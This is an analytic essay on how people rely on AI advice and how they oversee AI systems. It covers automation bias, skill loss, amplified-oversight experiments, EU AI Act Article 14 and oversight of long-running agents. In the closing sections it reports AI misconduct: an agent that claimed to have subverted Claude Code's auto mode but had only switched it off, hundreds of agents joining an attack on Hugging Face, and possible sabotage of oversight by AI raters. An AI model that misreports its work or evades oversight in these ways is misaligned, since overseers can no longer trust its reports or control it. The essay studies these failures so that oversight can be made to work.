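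Reliance is a behavior, so it can differ from trust, which is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly without ever assessing its advice. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show whether a radiologist relies appropriately on an AI that reads medical images.

### Measuring reliance

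Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer a question, show them the AI's advice, and then let them answer again. They calculate two rates from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at the start:

- The switching rate is how often she adopts the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI was right.
- The resistance rate is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong.

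They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether she was relying on the AI or on herself.

A hospital is more likely to have a simpler figure, the share of the radiologist's final decisions that match the AI's. The hospital can't tell from that figure alone whether she relies on the AI appropriately. The first image reader from the earlier example is right on 70 of 100 scans, and the radiologist is right on 65 without help. If every scan has only two possible answers, the two agree on 75 scans before she sees any advice, including 20 on which both are wrong. The table shows two ways she might handle the 25 on which they disagree.

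| | Good judge of advice | Poor judge of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when only the AI is right (15 scans) | 12 | 6 |
| Switches when only she is right (10 scans) | 2 | 8 |
| Switching rate | 80% | 40% |
| Resistance rate | 80% | 20% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 89% | 89% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 63% |

Both judges agree with the AI 89% of the time, but the good judge does better than the AI, while the poor judge does worse than she would have done alone.

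Schemmer's own experiment shows why the two rates also have to be read together. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and the AI was wrong on half the reviews they saw. Some participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 30% | 39% |
| Resistance rate | 72% | 69% |

Without explanations, people followed wrong advice 28% of the time, almost exactly as often as they followed right advice. They hardly distinguished between the two and seldom changed their minds, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% resistance to wrong advice as a sign that people could largely tell when advice was wrong. With explanations, people distinguished a little better, following right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time. The rise in the switching rate was only just significant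 (p = 0.05), and their final accuracy was still 56%.

Chatbots make reliance harder to measure, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes to their conversational nature, complex answers and versatility. A user may accept only part of an answer, or never form their own opinion to compare it with. Studying what people do during the conversation may help. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 that overreliance leaves traces in users' behaviour that the outcome of the task doesn't capture.

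### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice because they assume the machine knows better. It is easiest to see when people do worse with wrong advice than with none. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation picked the right one 8% of the time.

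People also follow wrong advice because checking it takes effort. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, an error takes two hours to repair, and checking an answer takes ten minutes. Someone who never checks spends an average of six minutes per answer on repairs, which is less than the ten minutes a check takes, so it is sensible not to check. This reasoning fails when an error does far more harm than two hours of lost work, or when the harm falls on somebody else, as when a radiologist saves time by skipping a check and her patient bears the risk.

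It may also matter whether people see the AI's advice before they form their own answer, because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested advice on two kinds of task. When people judged product reviews, the interface put the AI's answer and its highlighted words beside or on top of the text, and people more often said they had used the AI as a starting point. On law-school admission questions, where the advice was in a separate pane, they more often said they had used it to check an answer they already had. The tasks differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

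Finally, people often don't know where the AI tends to go wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which follow a pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random, nobody could learn when to overrule it, and the most accurate policy would be to follow either the person or the AI, whichever was better on average. People can learn to catch systematic errors, but only if they get feedback or someone tells them about the errors.

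People can also rely too little on AI advice. Some avoid an algorithm's advice because they consider it inferior, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own performance also tended to rely too little on the AI. A tutorial that showed them their mistakes helped, but it risked making reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves.

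### Explanations

Explanations might help people notice when an AI's reasons are bad. Bansal and Wu's team tested this with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged the sentiment of 50 beer or book reviews, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. They learned after each answer whether they were right, and earned bonuses for accuracy. Those who had AI advice saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

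On beer reviews, people given the AI's advice and a confidence score, but no explanation, were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether or not it was right, which helped when the answer was right and did harm when it was wrong.

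The team also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't rise. Doubting the AI's answer doesn't help much unless people can find a better one. Explanations written by a human expert did no better than the AI's, so poor writing was probably not the problem. The participants were crowdworkers, and doctors might benefit more from explanations in their own field.

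### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs, which they call cognitive forcing, meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. Depending on the design, people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table, based on 199 participants, pools the three designs and gives the share of meals for which people picked the right ingredient.

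| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI gave wrong advice, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these results imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right. It therefore seems to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance. That may still be worthwhile in a hospital where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

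The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or clicking. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that picks its interface by user satisfaction may well pick the wrong one. The forcing designs mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking.

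If the radiologist decides first, she has to read every scan in full before she sees the AI's marks, so the hospital saves none of her reading time. But the hospital gets a record of her independent judgement, which it needs to calculate the switching and resistance rates.

### Telling people where the AI fails

If people rely on an AI badly because they don't know its weak spots, one possible remedy is to tell them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this in the earlier experiment on hotel reviews and birds, which also included a satellite image task. The 225 participants worked without AI, with a simulated AI, or with the same AI and short warnings about its accuracy on particular kinds of case. A warning might be that the AI confused two species of woodpecker 80% of the time.

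People with warnings were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings, so their gains over people without AI on the reviews and the birds don't show that the warnings helped. For a hospital that already has an AI, the comparison between the two groups with AI matters most. With only 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. On the satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time, nothing made a significant difference.

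The woodpecker task provides the best evidence for warnings. People shown only the AI's answer identified the birds less accurately than people with no AI, and the warning removed that loss. In the fake-review task, the warnings didn't improve accuracy on the cases they covered. For some reviews, participants knew that the AI was right only 20% of the time. There were two possible answers, so they could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Apparently people don't find it natural to use bad advice this way.

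Warnings also made people rely more on the AI in cases without a warning. This helped in the experiment because the AI was 95% accurate in those cases. It would be dangerous if the developers had missed one of the AI's weaknesses, because people might take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

### Remedies for language models

Newer experiments have tried similar remedies with language models. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in images, then see a model's advice and answer again. They added a disclaimer to the advice, highlighted its uncertain parts, or left the answer implicit. This reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people who become warier of bad advice tend to become warier of good advice too. In some conditions, people also grew more confident after making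 the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues reported more promising results the same year in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give readers something specific to check, unlike a fluent justification.

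No remedy works reliably across studies. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to experts such as radiologists.

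### What happens to people's skills

All these experiments ended when the task did, but working with AI for months or years may also change what people can do without it. The mildest possibility is that people lose the improvement when they stop using AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study in which Wiles and colleagues found this among non-technical consultants and likened the AI to an exoskeleton. Those consultants kept the skills they already had. It is more serious if AI stops people from learning a skill or weakens one they already have.

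Two randomised experiments show that AI can reduce learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues assigned classes containing nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI. In a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower, though they didn't think they had done worse.

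Other classes used a tutoring version of GPT-4, which had teachers' guidance on each problem and gave hints instead of answers. Compared with the students without AI, these students scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The tutor prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores didn't lead to more learning. Because classes were randomly assigned to the versions, there is good evidence that the versions caused the differences. The experiment covered only a few sessions at one school, so it can't show whether the students caught up later.

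Shen and Tamkin's trial, which they carried out at Anthropic, concerned adults with a trade. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half of them could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. (In early pilots on another platform, about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers checked screen recordings in the main study.)

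The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010). That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper reports it as 17%. They didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

The gap was largest on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), probably because programmers without AI got more practice at it. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think working through those errors taught the group without AI how the library behaves. The researchers hadn't planned the breakdown by question type in advance, so it needs confirmation.

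How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. Those who had it write all their code, or kept asking it to fix their errors, averaged 24–39% on the quiz. Those who asked it only about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65–86%. But each group had only two to seven people, and they chose their own approach. Stronger or more curious programmers may prefer to ask about concepts, so the comparison can't show that asking about them protects learning.

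Because participants were randomly assigned, the study shows that access to AI lowered quiz scores. It doesn't establish that the effect lasts, since participants took the quiz right after the tasks and had no job that required them to know Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write code with less human input to reduce learning further, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after,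 a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a worrying result, but the study's design can't show that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison with centres that hadn't introduced AI, and something else may have changed. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have got used to waiting for its prompts without losing the ability to spot an adenoma, and that habit might fade within days. Introducing AI at randomly chosen centres, and testing doctors again after a period without it, would help to separate these explanations.

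### When a skill is worth losing

Some skills may be worth losing if the tool is dependable. Few engineers regret that they can't do long division quickly, and Shen and Tamkin expect remembering a programming language's exact syntax to matter less as AI writes more code.

The argument can hold even for a tool that is often unavailable. Suppose AI raises an endoscopist's detection rate from 28% to 32%, but her rate without it falls to 22%. Her patients are still better off on average if she has the AI for more than 60% of examinations, so occasional outages are a poor reason to refuse it.

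This calculation assumes that the tool fails independently of the cases and that everyone knows when it has failed. Neither assumption holds for someone whose job is to catch the tool's errors, because she needs her skill when the tool is wrong and has no signal of when that is.

Suppose an AI misreads 50 of every 1,000 scans, and a skilled radiologist catches 80% of those errors, so 10 reach patients. If years of relying on the AI reduce her catch rate to 40%, 30 errors will reach patients. Halving the AI's error rate would still leave 15. The AI would have to make two-thirds fewer errors to bring the number back to 10.

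The decline would also be hard to notice. The better the AI is, the less practice she gets at catching its errors, and when she misses one, she sees nothing unusual. The hospital can't count on her to report the problem, because she may not be aware of it, just as the students in Bastani's study didn't realise they had learned less. Someone who can recognise the tool's mistakes is also needed to establish that it is dependable.

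The reply holds again if something other than her judgement catches the errors, such as an automated test that reliably fails when code is wrong. Where no such check exists, the hospital would have to maintain her skill as a safety measure. It could have her read some scans without AI every week, which would give her practice and reveal any decline. This would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, and if the AI is more accurate than she is, the patients whose scans she reads alone would face some added risk.

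## Human oversight of AI as a form of collaboration

Human oversight means that people check an AI system's outputs or actions and can intervene. For example, a radiologist oversees an AI system that reads medical images by reviewing its reports. Companies that build AI models rely on oversight throughout a model's life. During training, people rate the model's outputs, and the company uses the ratings to change the model's behaviour. Before release, testers look for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. Once the model is in use, people approve, correct or stop what it does.

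People who oversee AI increasingly work with AI to do so. A rater may see an AI's list of possible errors before she scores an answer, and an AI monitor may select which of an agent's actions a person reviews. Safety work therefore depends on judgements that people and AI make together. A mistake in one of these judgements can spread, because a model trained on a bad rating may repeat the error for every user.

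In *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is mainly worried about systematic errors by raters. Suppose a coding model sometimes writes a tidy program with a hidden fault and sometimes a clumsy one that works. If raters who can't tell which one works choose at random, their errors roughly cancel out. But if 60% of them prefer the tidy program, training will teach the model to write faulty code, and collecting more ratings will only reinforce this.

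### Amplified oversight

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people judge AI outputs that they could not judge well unaided. Many researchers call it scalable oversight, but that term can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

Researchers have proposed several ways for AI to help people oversee AI. An AI critic can point out flaws in an answer. Two AIs can argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate. An AI can also break a hard question into parts that a person can check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the results so far as promising but mixed. For example, OpenAI's CriticGPT found more bugs than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

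Routing combines human and AI judgements by choosing between existing ones, whereas assistance changes the person's judgement before she gives it. Three linked studies tested both methods on tasks like those that overseers do. Only the first study found a clear benefit, which is informative because Rishub Jain was a lead researcher on all three.

### Checking a chatbot's facts

Jain's team at Google DeepMind studied how to check whether a chatbot's statements are true, a task AI companies already need people to do. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and had carefully chosen raters determine whether each was accurate. They also built an AI checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs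 that agreed with this verdict as the checker's confidence.

The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online participants without AI help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for these 280 sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

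The gain can't be large, because people handled only 14.6% of the sentences. They were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the checker on those, which raises overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, or 30 sentences.

The researchers then showed different parts of the checker's output to different groups. Search results and quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right, and did not fall when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

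People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the checker was right, at about 85%, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The debate version, which showed participants two full arguments for opposite verdicts, made no significant difference in either case, perhaps because there was so much text that people ignored it.

Routing reached 91.3% with more raters and majority votes among people who saw only the evidence. Not all of the rise from 89.3% should be attributed to the evidence, because people from the earlier experiments could join this one, so some of them had practised.

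With practice, people's unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. Routing still beat the checker alone, at 90.3%, but showing people the evidence without a verdict no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than working unaided. The advantage of routing is therefore better supported than the benefit of showing evidence. Evidence without a verdict was also the only one of nine forms of assistance to show a significant overall benefit, and with that many comparisons, one significant result could easily appear by chance.

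### Mixed tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested similar methods on many kinds of question. They collected 1,886 questions that tested skills including expert knowledge, reading long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them.

After the researchers set aside one group of questions that were too easy for the AI, the AI answered 68.9% of the remaining test questions correctly, and the majority of participants was right on 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from no gain. The researchers estimated that a real effect of this size would have reached statistical significance only about one time in twenty.

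Routing could gain little because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Together with the overall scores, this implies that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28%, so routing had to pick the right answer in roughly three-quarters of these disagreements to do as well as the AI by itself.

The researchers also tried two forms of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came on questions the AI had got right, where people gained 17.4 percentage points. Where the AI was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

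In the second, the AI divided each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents but did not help detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for instance, the AI produced questions about gardening and did not ask anyone whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, which was the point of the task.

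### A larger test on safety tasks

The third study, published by Shi and colleagues in October 2026, is the source of the earlier figures on who is right when people and AI disagree. It drew on 35,613 judgements from 416 people, on tasks that included spotting lies by AI models, recognising unsafe plans for robots, and finding sabotage in the records of AI agents. People alone were right on 12.7% of items, which left more room for improvement than in Xu's study.

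Some participants saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons. The table compares majority answers from participants with and without this help. The second row and the last figure in the fourth row are calculated from the study's other results.

| | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
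| Where Sonnet was right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Ceiling for perfect routing | 78.0% | about 72% |

The help made people much worse at correcting Sonnet's errors, which is an overseer's job. The first row doesn't show this harm, because overall accuracy barely changed. A second form of help, in which Google's Gemini split up the task, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy where Gemini was wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%.

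The effect also appeared on a task where mistakes could be dangerous. People without help recognised 89.7% of the unsafe robot plans, compared with 81.2% when they had candidate answers and 84.9% when the task was split up.

Seeing the right answer among the candidates did not help much either. On lie-detection items where Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who chose a listed candidate chose the right one. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they can't simply have been deferring to its ranking. Participants had even less to do in the split-up task. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so they mostly reviewed its work.

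These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the decline. The researchers collected the groups' answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. On two sets of questions, the AI that advised people could not search the web, but the AI they were compared with could. This may partly explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers.

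Routing didn't help on average. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, model, assistance and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing still averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

They also tried to use a pattern from Xu's study, in which people were better at noticing social manipulation and AI was better at noticing technical sabotage. A language model read each question and sent it to either people or AI, depending on which seemed better suited. On average this did no better than AI alone, so the pattern from Xu's tasks was little use on the new ones.

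### Why fact-checking worked

Routing by confidence works only if people do better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low. They did in the fact-checking study, where people beat the AI by more than 10 points on its low-confidence sentences. But in Xu's study, people without help did about 9 points worse than the AI on the questions where its confidence was lowest. The AI's low confidence was justified, but those questions were hard for people too.

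Confidence was also less informative in the two later studies. On Xu's deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In Shi's study, when one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet had stated more confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini 68%. Adjusting the confidence scores to match the true success rate doesn't fix this. A model that is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use its confidence to decide which questions to check.

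Another likely reason is that the fact-checkers could search the web instead of relying only on the AI. The most useful help gave them sources to read and left the verdict to them. Shi's participants, by contrast, saw proposed answers, and many of their tasks, such as judging whether an AI agent meant to mislead its user, had no obvious outside source to consult.

The fact-checking result is slightly inflated because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to test it. The later studies fitted their routing rules on separate questions. This difference in method can't explain the whole difference in results, since Shi's rules failed even when chosen with the results known.

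These explanations fit the results, but the studies also used different models, participants and tasks, so none of the explanations has been tested on its own. The obvious next experiment is to give Shi's participants evidence without a verdict, on the tasks where evidence exists. Shi and colleagues suggest this, and also suggest asking people for their own judgement first.

When cases are routed by confidence, people don't see an AI's confident mistakes. This is a bigger problem when the purpose is safety, because an AI trying to hide something could exploit it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that future AI raters might sabotage the rating process, and give this as one reason to keep people involved. A developer who took the risk seriously would also send people a random sample of the confident cases, even though this would lower average accuracy a little.

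### What European law requires

Governments have begun to write human oversight into law. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as some AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

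- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 26 of the EU AI Act as requiring deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

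The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Adding a second person helps less than it may seem to, because people tend to make the same mistakes, especially if both have seen the machine's answer.

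None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the 2 August 2026 start date of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. A hospital's image reader would normally fall under the later date. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

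### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), written before the EU adopted the Act, he examined policies that allow governments to use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decision. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- These policies assume that a person will catch the algorithm's mistakes.
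- The evidence shows that people often can't do this reliably.
- The policies therefore reassure the public and reduce scrutiny of the algorithm without preventing the harm that caused concern.

Suppose a welfare agency uses a score to flag possible fraud, and a caseworker must approve each decision to stop someone's benefits. She has 60 cases a day, with eight minutes for each, and can't see how the system arrived at the score. She approves nearly all of them. If a family wrongly loses its income, the agency can say that a trained official made the decision. The approval step shifts blame from the agency to the caseworker but does little to protect the family.

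Green would shift the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to show that using an algorithm was appropriate and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that Article 14 demands more than the rules Green criticised. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing". The natural way to satisfy the older law is to require a person to take part in each decision, as the welfare agency did. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. An overseer need not take part in every decision, but she must be able to intervene. A caseworker who approves everything because she has no time to think would not meet that standard.

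This is a good answer to the charge that the law accepts a token human, but a less convincing one to the claim that people can't do the job. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* itself acknowledges that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be when nobody agrees on what counts as safe. The duty concerning automation bias is especially weak, because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and a person can be aware of it and still follow wrong advice.

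It is also unclear who has to deal with automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for it unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer sets the caseworker's daily caseload, which may matter more than the design.

Another reply is that oversight fails because organisations arrange it badly, which they could fix. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out some of the conditions for better oversight. Overseers must know that they are allowed to override the system, and their training must include cases where the system is known to be wrong. Their careers must not suffer when overriding slows the work down, and they must see the system's confidence and limits when they decide.

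These conditions would help the caseworker but wouldn't guarantee success. Shi's participants had no manager pressing them to approve Sonnet's answers, and they still corrected fewer of its errors after seeing those answers. Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right, and it is compatible with Article 14. If regulators read "effectively" as a claim that a provider or deployer has to prove, they could require a trial with planted errors before accepting a person as a safeguard. Green's criticism will apply to the Act as well if they accept a training certificate and a stop button instead.

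Jain and colleagues go too far in calling complementarity a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14. Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which isn't the same as raising average accuracy. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be an effective overseer if she catches the system's serious errors, though the assisted participants in the experiments did badly at catching errors.

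### Agents that act for hours

The experiments and the welfare example all involve one judgement at a time. An AI agent that writes software or handles someone's email may take hundreds of actions in a row, and the obvious way to oversee it is to require human approval before each one.

Having a person approve every action quickly becomes impractical. If an agent acts every ten seconds for four hours, it takes 1,440 actions. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need 12 hours, three times as long as the agent took. The reviewer will either slow the agent down so much that there is little reason to use it, or start approving actions without reading them.

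Data from Anthropic suggest that users soon stop checking every step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In March 2026, Anthropic said that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

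The rise in interruptions is mildly encouraging because it suggests that many people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which may be a better use of their attention. But the figures don't show whether they step in at the right moments. A user may interrupt over an ugly layout but miss that the agent is about to delete her files. A 93% approval rate also doesn't show whether people review what they approve. If a user approves everything automatically, her approval lacks the information that gives the AI a reason to wait in the off-switch game.

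Watching AI agents work is also practical only when there are few enough of them. METR's August 2026 report on the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At one minute per item, one person would have needed almost 1,170 hours, or about seven months of full-time work, to read everything, so people could not have kept up by reviewing each step.

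One alternative is to make more of the decisions beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a repeating cycle of specification, running and inspection. A company might let an agent edit files in one folder, require it to stop before spending money or deleting anything, and review a record of its work afterwards to improve the rules. A person would then spend her time on a few decisions that are hard to undo.

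The proposal is compatible with Article 14 for agents that the Act classes as high-risk, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. Deciding what to anticipate could be the deployer's duty under Article 26, since the deployer knows what the agent is for. The provider would still have to build an agent that can follow rules written in advance and stop when it should. Those rules would cover only the situations someone had thought of, so people would still need a way to notice others.

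AI monitors could do part of that noticing. AISI expects automated filters to examine an agent's actions first, and people to confirm any costly response, such as shutting down a valuable project. The human auditors would then have a manageable number of cases, but these would be hard to judge, because the auditors may not know the code the agent was working on and some of the material may be too confidential for them to see.

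Auditors will also see very few harmful cases. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor who approves them all without looking will be right 99.9% of the time but will catch none of the harmful ones. AISI wants research on how to keep people alert in such conditions.

Airports have a similar problem with baggage screening, and some insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. A company could likewise show its auditors staged harmful actions, to give them practice and measure how many they miss. It would have to keep changing the staged actions, or the auditors would learn to recognise the tests and might still miss real harmful actions.

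## Does research on collaboration make AI safer?

Many people who study human-AI collaboration expect it to help keep AI under human control. They seldom write the argument out in full, but it needs four premises:

1. Systems built for joint work leave consequential decisions with people.
2. People in that position can use their power well.
3. Developers and users will keep people there even when full automation is cheaper or better.
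4. The research doesn't add more risk than it removes.

If safety means fewer errors, most of these premises are unnecessary. The Swedish screening trial cut radiologists' reading by almost half without a large rise in missed cancers, which is a benefit whether or not radiologists keep their influence. Keeping humans in control requires more, because people can lose control if any of the first three premises is false.

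### Is approving finished work still deciding?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a "tool" AI that would leave every decision to people. As the essayist Gwern recounts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool AI calculates which action would score best and shows the result to a person, while an "agent" AI makes the same calculation and then takes that action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route and the driver chooses whether to take it.

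Gwern doubts that this is as safe as it sounds. The AI's summary may leave out a drawback that would have mattered to the person, and people check less as they come to trust the system. People can also keep every individual choice and still lose influence over the result. For example, when thousands of drivers follow a map app's suggestions, traffic patterns across a city change, even though no driver decided where the traffic would go.

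Much current work falls between Karnofsky's two categories, because an agent acts for hours and a person then approves what it has done. Whether that approval is a real decision depends on the kind of work. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda published online in 2026, distinguishes destination-focused research, which has a known end point, from direction-focused research, which follows a hunch to see where it leads. A reviewer can check the result if an agent is fixing a failing test, but if the agent spends a week exploring why a model behaves oddly, the reviewer would also need to know which explanations it dropped and why.

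Suppose the agent makes 20 choices during that week, each between two options. It could have written any of about a million reports, but the reviewer can only accept the one it wrote or send it back. She may not even know what she is accepting. The agenda gives a real example in which a researcher asked Claude Code to find ways of subverting its own "auto mode". The agent reported a success, and the researcher told it to refine the attack. A later search of the log showed that the agent had simply turned auto mode off.

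Approving or rejecting a proposal can be a real decision if the main question is whether to go ahead. A regulator who refuses to license a drug stops it, no matter who chose the molecule. Approval amounts to deciding when the approver can see the important alternatives and her refusal changes what happens, but it amounts to much less if the agent has already settled the important questions without her seeing them.

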